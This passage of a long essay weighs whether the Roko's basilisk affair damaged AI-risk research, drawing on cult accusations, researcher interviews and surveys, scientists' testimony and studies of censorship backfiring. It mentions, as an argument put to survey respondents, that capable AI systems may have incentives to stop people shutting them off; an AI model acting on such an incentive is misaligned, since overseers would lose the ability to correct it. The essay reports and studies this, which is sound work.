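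His evidence for the cult is mostly about beliefs and money. He mentions wealthy donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and proposals for airstrikes on data centres. He then copies Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society, and inserts AI terms in brackets to show how well it fits. The fit is loose, since "AI bans" appear both as the dramatic event that believers demand and as the purified world that is supposed to follow.

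The LessWrong post he links to is Jessica Taylor's 2021 essay *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, describes psychiatric crises among people around the two organisations, including her own, and a period when MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. Her account supports a charge of cultishness much better than a forum post from 2010 does. She mentions the basilisk as one of several subjects in an essay by a community member who later died by suicide, but she associates that death with extreme scrupulosity and the splinter group around LaSota. She also objects to treating "cult" as the main problem, because ordinary companies often damage their employees' mental health too.

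Taylor recalls that people were already worried about MIRI being a cult when she joined in 2015. She says this was because its members held an unusual ideology and believed that humanity's fate rested with a few people, often themselves. The Slate article had appeared a year earlier, so the basilisk may have contributed to the worry, but those reasons would have been enough without it.

The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* connects Andreessen's charge with a quarrel over money. OpenAI's founders had set it up as a non-profit to take the dangers of AI seriously, but its incentives changed as investment poured in, and Silicon Valley became increasingly frustrated with rationalists. If that is right, somebody would probably have made the charge once caution began to threaten profits, whatever had happened on LessWrong in 2010.

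The Trump administration's attacks in 2025 were mostly accusations of self-interest. In October David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", that is, frightening people to get rules that suited its business. Pietsch (2025) quotes the accusation in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, and it mentions neither a cult nor the basilisk. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, argued that the AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about losing influence, according to Fortune (2025).

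The following month Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune (2025) describes as an alleged $1 billion plot by billionaires in effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with money and time. Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of AI and traced much of their money to a few donors. The story of Roko's basilisk, in which people sincerely frightened themselves, is of little use to a politician who accuses people of spreading fear for profit.

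Critics also call effective altruism quasi-religious, for reasons that have little to do with Roko. In the same Fortune article, Adelstein, who defends the movement, said he would like to see a cult dedicated to saving 50,000 lives a year. He added that wealthy people taking a risk seriously is no reason to doubt that it is serious.

Critics can also compare AI risk to religion without relying on the basilisk. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski called concern about AI risk "Religion 2.0" because it promises immortality and a God whom believers build themselves, in a talk that Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarises. His objections to the argument itself included that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing, and that someone as intelligent as Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier.

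*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student paper, expresses 95% confidence that predictions of an AI apocalypse resemble religious narratives and that this should make them at least somewhat less credible. The student was unsure how much less, and admitted distrusting anything that looks like a religious narrative. A reader with that distrust would have been sceptical of superintelligence from the start.

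Worries about cults are also older than Roko's post. Yudkowsky warned in his 2007 essay "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult" that any group with a purpose tends to become cultish unless its members resist. The essay shows that he thought the danger worth discussing, but not that outsiders were accusing his own group. At least one person, waitingforgodel, did blame the ban for making SIAI seem cult-like to him.

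### Readers who had not made up their minds

Critics who cite the basilisk usually have other objections too. Burneko, who judges AI by its present products, would presumably find the idea of extinction by AI laughable even if he had never heard of Roko. But the Hinternet essayist, who also has an argument of his own, admits that the story had lowered his expectations, so it had some effect on him.

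Prominent critics are also the wrong people to test the claim on, because someone who writes a long essay against AI risk has already decided and has had time to collect reasons. An undecided computer scientist who hears the story, laughs and goes back to work is unlikely to publish that reaction.

Suppose 1,000 researchers hear about the basilisk, of whom 600 already reject AI risk, 300 already take it seriously and 100 are undecided. The story persuades 20 of the undecided to ignore the subject. If all 620 sceptics then mention the basilisk when asked for their reasons, about 97% of them would have rejected AI risk anyway. A defender of LessWrong could truthfully say that the story was almost never the real reason, but the field would still have lost 20 people, which would have been a serious loss in 2010, when hardly anyone worked on the problem.

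The basilisk may still have influenced a writer who doesn't mention it. Andreessen says the cult is obvious to everyone in the San Francisco Bay Area. That kind of reputation builds over years from gossip and half-remembered articles, and by 2023 the basilisk had been part of the gossip for more than a decade.

The story is also convenient because repeating a joke about the basilisk takes a minute and makes the speaker sound well informed, while working through the arguments about superintelligence takes days. The scholar Alan Jacobs made a related complaint in marginal notes on Andreessen's essay. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objected that shouting about a cult does not answer the question of whether it will. Someone who already has an answer loses little by dismissing the question this way, but an undecided person who does so may never consider it.

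Without the basilisk, an undecided person might have found another excuse to dismiss AI risk research. By 2023 there were several, including Bankman-Fried's fraud and Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes. There were fewer in 2014, when Slate published its article on the basilisk, so the story probably made more difference in the years just after that than it does now.

### Looking strange on purpose

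The second claim starts from Ozy Frantz's objection to Hurford's advice to ration strange opinions. Frantz, who later wrote about rationalist cults as Ozy Brennan, asked readers to imagine a writer who follows this advice. The writer agrees with the audience about nearly everything for years, then uses the resulting goodwill to passionately defend insects. The audience decides that somebody who used to be normal has gone crazy, and hopes the writer will go back to attacking Republicans. Frantz argues that writers who sound conventional attract conventional readers, who will not follow when the unusual idea arrives, while openly odd writers attract readers who might.

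According to this argument, SIAI would have gained little by attracting computer scientists with talk of reliable software and only later telling them that it feared human extinction. People who had stayed on LessWrong through discussions of parallel worlds and simulated torture were unlikely to leave over the idea of superintelligence.

Katja Grace gives a more mixed account in *The economy of weirdness*, which describes several ways being strange might help or hurt. In one of them, most people dislike a strange trait a little and a few like it a lot. Whether this helps depends on what a person needs from others. Someone who wants a job or a hearing on routine matters only needs most people to think they are basically all right. Someone who wants others to move to another continent or pay for an experimental research organisation needs a few people to be very enthusiastic, and can get by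 even if the trait puts off everyone else. Grace suggests that a trait that 90% of people dislike may be worth having if the remaining 10% like it.

SIAI in 2010 was an experimental research organisation that depended on donors, so the trade-off could have suited it. Grace's account also weakens Hurford's argument that each further strange idea loses more support. Suppose someone holds five unusual views, each of which appeals to half the public. If the appeal of each view is independent, only about 3% of people will like all five, but if the same half likes every one, adding the fifth view loses no support. Readers who enjoy decision theory may well also enjoy speculating about superintelligence, so the basilisk could combine several odd ideas without putting off many more of them.

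But Grace sees a difficulty for people who want to spread an idea and not just be liked, because people who dislike someone tend to dislike that person's causes too. She adds that an individual and an organisation can want different things. A campaigner may want to promote both whales and bad haircuts, while the whale charity would much prefer that the campaigner promote only whales. Roko and other LessWrong members wanted to discuss whatever interested them, but SIAI needed people to listen to its warnings about AI.

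Grace also observes that strangeness often counts against a person because of what it suggests about them. An interviewer is likely to think that an applicant in a torn shirt doesn't know the custom, but not if he explains that he tore it on a bush on the way in. The ban prevented LessWrong members from giving a similar explanation. If they had been free to say publicly that Roko's argument was a criticism of CEV and that most of them rejected it, outsiders would have inferred much less about them from the post. Grace is unsure how strange it is good to be, but thinks that some people should probably be strange and others more normal.

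Bensinger, who wrote the 2015 correction of the basilisk story, goes further and argues that being too careful can keep a subject disreputable. His example is how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities, became a respectable topic in 2014. Stephen Hawking had written a careful essay about it, but Bensinger thinks Hawking's caution made readers think they could easily embarrass themselves by discussing it. Then Elon Musk tweeted about *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and remarked that building AGI was "summoning the demon". Journalists prepared to report a gaffe, but Musk had a good reputation and AI was making news, so few people joined in, and it became acceptable to discuss AGI.

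Bensinger believed that many AI researchers kept their thoughts about AGI private for fear of sounding weird. He therefore accepted much of the case that fear of ridicule held the field back, but he recommended speaking more bluntly so that researchers could see that others thought the same. His account also gives some support to the claim that the basilisk did little harm. Slate spread the story in the same year that Musk spoke, and the subject still became respectable.

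Musk's example is much weaker evidence that the basilisk helped. Hawking's essay may have prepared the audience for Musk, and one example can't separate the effects of bluntness, fame and timing. Musk was also using vivid language to make the field's central claim, that advanced AI is dangerous, while the basilisk draws attention to a side issue that most of the field rejects. The basilisk also came from an anonymous forum user without a prestigious affiliation. In *Weirdness points*, Gwern suggests that such affiliations can make others more tolerant of a person's odd ideas, and that Bostrom benefited enormously from his connection with Oxford.

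Taylor's career shows that the ideas behind the basilisk could attract well-qualified researchers. She had a master's degree from Stanford and a job offer from Google when she accepted lower pay to work at MIRI. She had already concluded on her own that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is rational, and she liked being among people who cared about getting such questions right. She knew that some people called MIRI a cult, but she did not think an unusual ideology mattered as long as it was reasonable. She considers some of her research there among her best.

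Taylor was not drawn in by the basilisk, so her case shows only that people who like the ideas behind it can become capable researchers. An account by someone who first heard of AI risk through Roko's story and then worked on it would be much better evidence. Taylor was also at the start of her career, and recruiters wanted established scientists too, because a respected professor with one odd opinion makes it safer for others to hold that opinion. A dozen enthusiasts without positions cannot do that. People who like unorthodox ideas may also judge them badly. Brennan found that some people who arrived wanting a new way to think were vulnerable to the leaders of the groups that went wrong.

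Grace's suggestion that some people be strange and others normal might have satisfied both sides. Speculation could have had a forum, and scientists could have joined a separate institute without embarrassment. That was difficult in 2010 because Yudkowsky was the best-known figure at both the forum and the institute.

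## What scientists knew and what put them off

Neither side in the dispute has cited a survey of scientists about the basilisk. LessWrong's 2016 survey measured anxiety among the site's current and former members, so it can't show what outside computer scientists think. The evidence about scientists is therefore indirect. The researchers Vael Gates and Severin Field have each asked AI specialists what they know about AI risk and why they doubt it. A few scientists have also explained why they kept their distance from rationalists.

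### How much researchers had heard

In February and March 2022, Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the study's summary page, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations.

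The invitations offered payment and asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety, so dislike of the AI safety community should not have stopped anyone from replying. But usually fewer than 5% replied, and Gates thought the low response rate favoured friendly, sociable people who wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn some money. The median age was 30, and 38 of the 97 interviewees were doctoral students. All the interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT, so they are now a historical record of what researchers thought.

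Among the interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. More than seven years after Slate published its article on the basilisk, most of these researchers did not know the usual name for the work that the story had supposedly discredited. Some of them may still have heard of the basilisk, but any who had never heard of the field could not have decided to avoid it.

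Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured familiarity in more detail. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded (about 10%). About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge. The table shows how familiar the respondents were with four terms from AI safety.

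| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting an AI to pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
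| Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) | Pursuing what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

The last row matters most for the basilisk because Roko's post was an attack on CEV. Anyone who has read a careful account of the episode knows at least a little about CEV. No more than 23% of Field's respondents knew that much, which limits how many could have corrected the story. Many more could have heard a version in which an AI tortures people who did not help to build it, because popular versions usually leave CEV out.

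### The reasons they gave

Gates put two arguments to the interviewees. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off or limiting them. For each argument, 55 of the 97 interviewees said at some point in the conversation that it was valid.

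Those who rejected the first argument often expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or to catch it in testing. Some pointed out that people are imperfectly aligned with one another too, and others thought an AI would not need to be perfectly aligned. Interviewees usually answered the second argument by saying that designers would choose goals that create no such incentive, and that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine. Seventeen interviewees worried more about people misusing AI, and eleven thought humanity faced more dangerous large-scale risks. Among the 22% who believed nobody would ever build AI with broadly human abilities, the most common reason was that they could not see current progress leading to it.

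This list of common reasons does not include the basilisk, LessWrong or cults. The full interviews would be a better test, and anyone can search for those words in the anonymised transcripts that 83 researchers agreed to let Gates publish. *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), a transcript published under the researcher's real name, contains none of the three words, although Gates removed some passages.

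Even if none of the 83 transcripts mentioned the basilisk, that would be weaker evidence than it seems. Gates mainly asked researchers whether particular arguments were valid, not what they thought of the people making them. Gates also belonged to the AI safety community, as Duvenaud learned during the interview. A polite researcher who thought the community was a cult might not say so to one of its members.

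Field's survey partly shares this weakness. Field had Claude, an AI language model, extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then rewrote the top nine as statements for respondents to rate. None of the nine is about LessWrong or the character of people who worry about AI. The table lists some of the statements and the share of respondents who agreed with each.

| Statement | Agreed |
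|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

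Many respondents doubted that the danger was large or near but still thought their colleagues should be concerned about it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the subject had become disreputable among AI researchers, although people who respected the subject may have been more likely to answer the survey.

Field also asked open questions, where respondents could complain about people as well as arguments. One complained that a passage predicting rapid progress echoed the books of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which extrapolate the growth in computing power. Another found "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". A third said the top misconception was that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. These answers support one part of the view that the episode drove scientists away. Researchers evidently do judge warnings about AI by what the warnings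 remind them of, though in the answers Field published, that was Kurzweil and Hollywood films.

Writing style matters too. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, machine learning researchers rated several introductions to the subject. They preferred a series by Jacob Steinhardt, who works in machine learning, and tended not to like pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. According to Field's summary, Gates similarly found that such researchers want technical writing by their peers and less philosophy. Roko's post would have suited them very badly, but so would most other LessWrong posts from 2010.

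Gates also asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment, the question that matters most for recruitment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who declined usually had other priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates concludes that researchers want to know which alignment problems are close to their present work, and that recruiters should offer them concrete projects instead of general philosophical ideas. Even with a perfect reputation, SIAI could have offered few such projects in 2010.

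### Whether knowing more made researchers more dismissive

Neither study recorded who knew about Roko's basilisk, so neither can show directly whether the story made people more dismissive. The closest substitute is general familiarity with the field, since people who have read more about AI risk have had more chances to come across the story.

Researchers familiar with AI safety ideas were, if anything, more sympathetic to them. Among the interviewees Gates asked about working on alignment, 36% of those who had already heard of it were interested or already doing such work, compared with 27% of those who had not. Among Field's respondents, 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that the risks are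 overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

These results count against the idea that learning more about AI risk research commonly repels people. Field suspects that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism, but the scepticism may sometimes come first. A researcher who dismissed AI risk after hearing about the basilisk, and read no more about it, would not learn what scalable oversight means. She would then appear in Field's survey as someone unfamiliar with the research.

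Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees five or six months after the interviews, and 82 replied. About half said that the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said that it had led them to do something new at work. They were answering the person who had interviewed them, which probably raised both figures. Still, a researcher who changes her mind after one conversation probably had not had the subject explained to her before, and is unlikely to have held it in firm contempt.

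Reading had less effect than conversation. Field gave each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' opinions barely changed, even after a vivid warning. If warnings hardly change experts' minds, a magazine article mocking the people who give them may not change many either. The comparison is loose because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, and people may remember a joke longer than an argument.

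Fear of ridicule should make researchers franker in private than in public, but it is harder to test. *“AI Risk Discussions” website*, the announcement of the transcripts, reports that two researchers, Michael Littman and Duvenaud, let Gates publish their interviews under their own names. Most of the others may have feared for their reputations, or may have seen no reason to give up their privacy.

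Gates found that interviewees at more highly ranked universities were more sympathetic to the arguments, and that sympathetic interviewees tended to have more influential publications. Well-placed scientists risk less by voicing unusual opinions, but this probably doesn't mean that the others were holding back, since the interviews were private and older researchers were not noticeably more sympathetic than younger ones. Gates also cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a group that polls AI researchers, in which people early in their careers, who have the most to lose if colleagues laugh at them, seemed more worried than their seniors. Ridicule had evidently not stopped them from worrying, though it might still have kept them from speaking publicly or choosing the topic for a thesis.

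### Scientists who kept their distance

The account of Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is the best evidence that ridicule mattered. He had known Yudkowsky since about 2006 and shared many of the rationalists' interests, but he did not call himself a rationalist until June 2025, after a blogging conference in Berkeley. In *Guess I’m A Rationalist Now*, he gives four reasons for the delay.

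Aaronson had found rationalists "bizarrely, inexplicably obsessed" with the possibility that AI would soon become superhuman. He also felt out of place among them, because he was a married professor with two children and they were in their twenties, lived in group houses, and experimented with sex and drugs. To him, they gave off some of the "vibes of a cult, with Eliezer as guru", because Yudkowsky wrote in parables and taught that a select few had to steer the future. His deepest reason for keeping his distance was fear that people whose approval he craved, including academic colleagues, would sneer at him.

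He does not mention the basilisk, but he names RationalWiki, for years the main source on the episode, and SneerClub, a forum that mocks rationalists, as two of the groups that were laughing. The story may therefore have been part of the ridicule he feared. Still, he attributes the cultish impression to Yudkowsky's style and message, and he could have formed it without hearing of Roko.

Aaronson was already spending some of his time on AI alignment by the time he accepted the rationalist label. In *Book Review*, a 2019 post about the journalist Tom Chivers's book on the rationalists, he describes how he had begun to change his mind. He had once disliked the community's "cultier aspects" and thought that AI risk distracted people from climate change. Then deep learning advanced quickly, and AI risk researchers published papers with problems he could imagine working on. Around the same time,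 his former student Paul Christiano left quantum computing to work on AI risk. Aaronson also admired the blogger Scott Alexander, whom he called "perhaps the least culty cult leader in human history", and was grateful to the rationalists who stood by him when feminist bloggers attacked him in late 2014.

The 2019 post does not name the basilisk either. Two accounts written almost six years apart both mention cultishness, so it was a real obstacle for him and not something he thought of afterwards. They also show that he overcame it and changed his opinion of AI risk because of the progress of AI and the quality of the research, neither of which depended on anyone correcting the story.

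Aaronson's visit in 2025 is also relevant to the view that the community has a real fault. He reported that people at the conference argued with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone else, and he thought the gathering resembled a cult only in the way the early Royal Society did. But he was among friends, stayed for a few days, and visited ten years after the ban on discussing the basilisk ended, so his impression is better evidence about the community in 2025 than about the community that accepted the ban.

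Duvenaud, a machine learning professor at the University of Toronto, reacted differently to the same strangeness. In his interview with Gates he described AI safety as a "weird little community of very serious, dedicated, impressive, thoughtful people". He had stayed close to it largely because he liked the people in it, and he worried that the field would get worse once it became respectable and attracted people who cared about status. He joked that enough people "drank the hard version of the AI safety Kool-Aid" to keep the field funded, a reference to the mass poisoning of the Jonestown cult in 1978.

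Duvenaud had contributed less to AI safety than he wanted to because he had abandoned papers whose results seemed too obvious, not because of concerns about reputation. Other people then published the same results, and their papers were useful. He thought that some researchers stayed out because the field was obscure. His case supports the claim that an odd community can attract a good scientist, though he admired its members for their honesty with themselves. He did not say that their strange ideas had attracted him, and he never mentioned Roko's basilisk.

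A reader with a technical background, who commented on Aaronson's 2025 post as "SR", met rationalists and effective altruists at college and found the effective altruists "a bit culty". SR gradually lost interest in puzzles whose supposedly rational answer was to behave like a psychopath, and wondered why some rationalists worried about abstract theories of what generates the universe instead of learning physics. SR attributed this reaction to the community's ordinary conversation, though it is the sort one would expect the basilisk to cause.

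Testimony of this kind comes disproportionately from scientists who were won over, because those who lost interest for good seldom explain why. Aaronson wrote about his doubts because he had overcome them, and Duvenaud agreed to an interview about AI because the subject interested him.

### What happened after the Slate article

If publicity from the July 2014 Slate article had done serious damage, it should have shown soon afterwards. In January 2015, many AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter called for research to keep increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial. The signatures were public, so anyone who feared the association could easily avoid it by not signing. The letter would have been very hard to organise if the Slate article had made researchers too embarrassed to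 be associated with the subject.

A smaller loss could easily have gone unnoticed, because other things were drawing attention to AI risk during the same months. Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, Musk was issuing warnings, and machine learning was advancing quickly. Suppose 200 researchers would have become interested over those six months without the Slate article, and the article discouraged ten of them. The number of interested researchers would still have grown by 190, and nobody could have predicted the growth accurately enough to notice that ten were missing.

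A loss of 100 people would also have left some growth, but it is much harder to believe. The story would have had to reach at least 100 of those 200 people within half a year, and if it reached only 100, it would have had to put off all of them. If it put off one in five of the people it reached, the field would have lost at most 40, even if all 200 had heard it. The timing is therefore evidence against a large effect, mainly because a single story had so little time to spread.

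The letter is not a perfect test even of that. Signing it required much less than agreeing with Yudkowsky, and a computer scientist could sign it while thinking LessWrong was ridiculous. Well-known scientists, whose names matter most on such a letter, also have the least to fear from ridicule. The list of names would not show whether a doctoral student had dropped the subject in the autumn of 2014.

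Aaronson's history fits the same pattern. He began moving closer to the rationalists at the end of 2014, a few months after the article appeared, because of how they treated him. He is only one person, but he knew the community well and cared a great deal about what his colleagues thought, so he was the sort of scientist the story might have driven further away.

The second burst of publicity came in May 2018, with the news about Musk and Grimes. Five years later, many of the best-known scientists in AI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of NeurIPS authors, and according to Field, roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. The statement and the survey show that any harm from the 2018 publicity was too small to keep the subject on the fringe, but they don't show that there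 was none, because by then ChatGPT had given researchers far stronger reasons to think about the subject.

### How many researchers the story may have cost

Multiplying three numbers gives a rough estimate of the share of AI researchers whom the story put off working on AI risk: the share who have heard it, the share who would otherwise have been open to the work, and the share of people in both groups for whom the story was the deciding factor. Only the second number is based on any measurement.

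| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard the story | 5% | 20% | 50% | Assumed |
| Would otherwise consider working on AI risk | 13% | 20% | 24% | Low and high from Gates's interviews; middle assumed |
| The story decided the matter | 1% | 5% | 20% | Assumed |
| Lost per 1,000 researchers | 0.07 | 2 | 24 | Calculated |

The measured figures come from the 13 interviewees who were potentially interested in alignment research. They were 24% of the 55 who gave an answer, which is probably too high because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. They were 13% of all 97 interviewees, which is probably too low because it counts everyone who did not answer as uninterested. In the middle case, 200 of every 1,000 researchers have heard the story, 40 of those 200 would otherwise have considered the work, and the story puts off two of the 40.

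The high case assumes that half of all AI researchers know the story, although only 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment. A joke involving celebrities can reach more people than a technical term, so this is possible but seems unlikely. The high case also assumes that the story was decisive for one in five, although the known reasons for staying out of AI risk research are mostly about timing, evidence and a lack of suitable problems.

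If researchers count as open to AI risk when they accept the basic argument, even if they would never work on it, the second number rises to 57%, because 55 of Gates's 97 interviewees called the first argument valid at some point. The middle estimate then becomes about 6 per 1,000 and the high estimate about 57 per 1,000, but most of the people lost would have been sympathisers rather than recruits.

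The share of potential recruits whom the story put off does not depend on the measured number, which cancels out. That share is the proportion who heard the story multiplied by the proportion for whom it was decisive, which gives 0.05% in the low case, 1% in the middle and 10% in the high. Both proportions are assumptions, so people could accept every figure that Gates and Field collected and still disagree about whether the episode was a disaster or hardly mattered.

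Knowing the story and being open to AI risk are probably related, which the calculation also doesn't account for. People who read about AI risk for pleasure are more likely to come across the basilisk. If researchers open to AI risk are twice as likely as other researchers to have heard the story, and the overall share stays at 20%, a third of the open group have heard it and the middle estimate rises from 2 to about 3.3 per 1,000. The estimate rises further if researchers who have never heard the story avoid the subject because their colleagues laugh at it. On the other side, the calculation leaves out anyone the story attracted.

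Two researchers in 1,000 is a small loss for a large profession. If there were 10,000 AI researchers in 2014, the middle estimate would mean that 20 of them stayed away from AI risk research, which was then a very small field. In 2026, when AI companies employ their own safety researchers, the loss of 20 would be much less noticeable.

Estimates this small also explain why interviews might never turn up a case. If the story put off 2 researchers in every 1,000, a random sample of 97 would have about an 82% chance of containing none of them. If it put off 24 in every 1,000, that chance would fall to about 9%. A thorough search of Gates's transcripts could therefore cast doubt on the high estimate, if such people would have admitted their reason, but it could not distinguish the middle estimate from the low one.

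A new survey could at least replace the first assumption with data. If 400 randomly chosen AI researchers answered the question "Have you heard of Roko's basilisk?" and 20% said yes, the true share would probably lie between 16% and 24%. It would be much harder to find out how many of them lost interest in AI risk because of the story, since people forget why they lost interest.

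## What the community changed in handling speculative ideas

LessWrong changed how it treats the basilisk. Its moderators had let the ban lapse by 2015, its members wrote a page explaining Roko's argument, and in 2023 a moderator wrote a guide for readers frightened by the idea. It is much harder to show that the episode changed how anyone handles other ideas. Some organisations concerned with AI risk now have secrecy policies, but these mostly cover dangerous technology, which people worried about before Roko posted.

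### The stated lessons

LessWrong's page on the basilisk advises anyone who has truly dangerous information to be careful about suppressing it visibly, because doing so attracts attention. Yudkowsky admitted in 2014 that he should have made clear he did not believe Roko, since people took his public rebuke as a sign that he agreed. When Bensinger announced the end of the ban, he said it had silenced the members who could have corrected mistakes about the site.

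Yudkowsky never went as far as the other two. He regretted shouting, but still held that experts should not discuss an information hazard even to refute it. The page's editors warned that one unusual incident might not support any strong conclusion.

Later events are good evidence for two of these lessons. An outsider took Yudkowsky's rebuke as a sign of belief, and members could not answer on their own site. The lesson about visible suppression concerns how people react to censorship in general, so it needs evidence from other cases.

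The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already recommended restraint. "In many cases, the best response is no response," he writes in *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). The same sentence appears in a draft archived in December 2009, seven months before Roko's post.

Bostrom's reason was also different. He thinks information is usually so valuable that people invest too little in finding and spreading it, even after allowing for the hazards. That would not have persuaded Yudkowsky, who saw no benefit to anyone in reading about the basilisk. Bostrom's suggestion that more information may be the best response to some hazards of partial knowledge fits the case better, since a frightened reader might have heard the threat but not the objections.

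Bostrom also points out that people can reduce a hazard without censorship, for example by doing less research on a subject or by choosing a careful format for it. He warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. But he presents arguments both for holding back some research and for free inquiry, and leaves open whether more knowledge makes people safer.

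### Whether suppression spreads an idea

A commenter under Bensinger's announcement disputed the lesson about visible suppression. The commenter argued that people hear about censorship only when it fails, so it might succeed 99% of the time. If moderators delete 1,000 posts and 990 vanish unnoticed, an outsider will know only about the ten deletions that caused a scandal, and may conclude that deletion always backfires.

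The commenter's example was Reddit, where moderators can remove a comment without telling its author, who still sees it. Another participant doubted that active users would take long to notice. The commenter replied that the moderators of a technology forum there had used a program to remove every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed, and declared that the Streisand effect is false. A third participant then linked to a Reddit user who had not noticed a hidden ban for three years. The commenter's claim is still too strong, because attempts to suppress information do sometimes draw attention to it, even if rarely.

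Researchers can avoid this problem by starting from a restriction and measuring what follows, whether or not it causes a scandal. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) does this for Instagram, which China blocked on 29 September 2014 during protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 posts from that September and October tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone posting from there after the block needed a virtual private network (VPN), software that gets around such restrictions. The average number of daily users in the sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% stayed.

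The block attracted no new users to Instagram, and Hobbs and Roberts conclude that it did not cause a Streisand effect. They instead found what they call a gateway effect: people who installed a VPN to keep using Instagram could also open Twitter, Facebook and the political Wikipedia pages that China had blocked long before. Many did, including people who had shown no earlier interest in politics, so the block increased the use of these sites even though it reduced the use of Instagram.

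The same study suggests that censorship works well once people are used to it. Before the Instagram block, roughly 0.026% of mainland internet users posted on Twitter on a given day, compared with about 1.7% in Hong Kong, where Twitter was freely available. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports a field experiment in China with a similar implication. Free access to an uncensored internet did not by itself lead people to look for politically sensitive information, but temporary encouragement had a lasting effect.

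LessWrong's ban on discussing the basilisk may have had a small gateway effect. Frightened readers who could not find answers there wrote to RationalWiki, whose editors also had many criticisms of LessWrong. But Hobbs and Roberts attribute the gateway effect they found to habit, and hardly anyone was in the habit of reading about the basilisk.

Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, tested the Streisand effect more directly. They compared loans of the 25 titles that American schools and libraries had banned most often with loans of similar, unbanned books. Because bans began at different times in different states, the researchers could separate the effect of a ban from changes that affected all books. Loans of the banned books rose by 12% relative to the others, and by 11.2% even in states without bans. The whole increase came from books by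 less famous authors, and books that attracted a lot of attention on Twitter gained more.

Roko's post had similar advantages, since he was unknown outside LessWrong and people argued about the ban in public. But the 2015 objection applies to this study too. The researchers chose the 25 titles for their prominence, and each had been banned more than five times. A book that one school board quietly removed may have lost its readers. The increase is also modest, since a book that would otherwise have had 1,000 loans had 1,120.

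The evidence therefore supports the narrower lesson that suppressing an obscure idea can spread it if many people notice the suppression. Yudkowsky's shouting and years of deletions were very noticeable. If he had removed the post without comment, most outsiders might never have heard of it, although Roko was a prolific member and others had already read and answered him.

However, a moderator who deletes things without anyone noticing will rarely find out which deletions were wrong. Members could tell Yudkowsky that the ban was a mistake only because they knew about it.

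### How LessWrong treats the subject now

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023), a guide by a LessWrong moderator, is the clearest sign of a change in practice. According to the guide, a new user writes to the site about once a month in fear of the basilisk or some other acausal threat. Raemon names the basilisk and reprints a long passage from Yudkowsky's 2014 explanation. The passage includes Yudkowsky's rule that experts should never say why such an idea fails, which Raemon breaks by publishing the guide.

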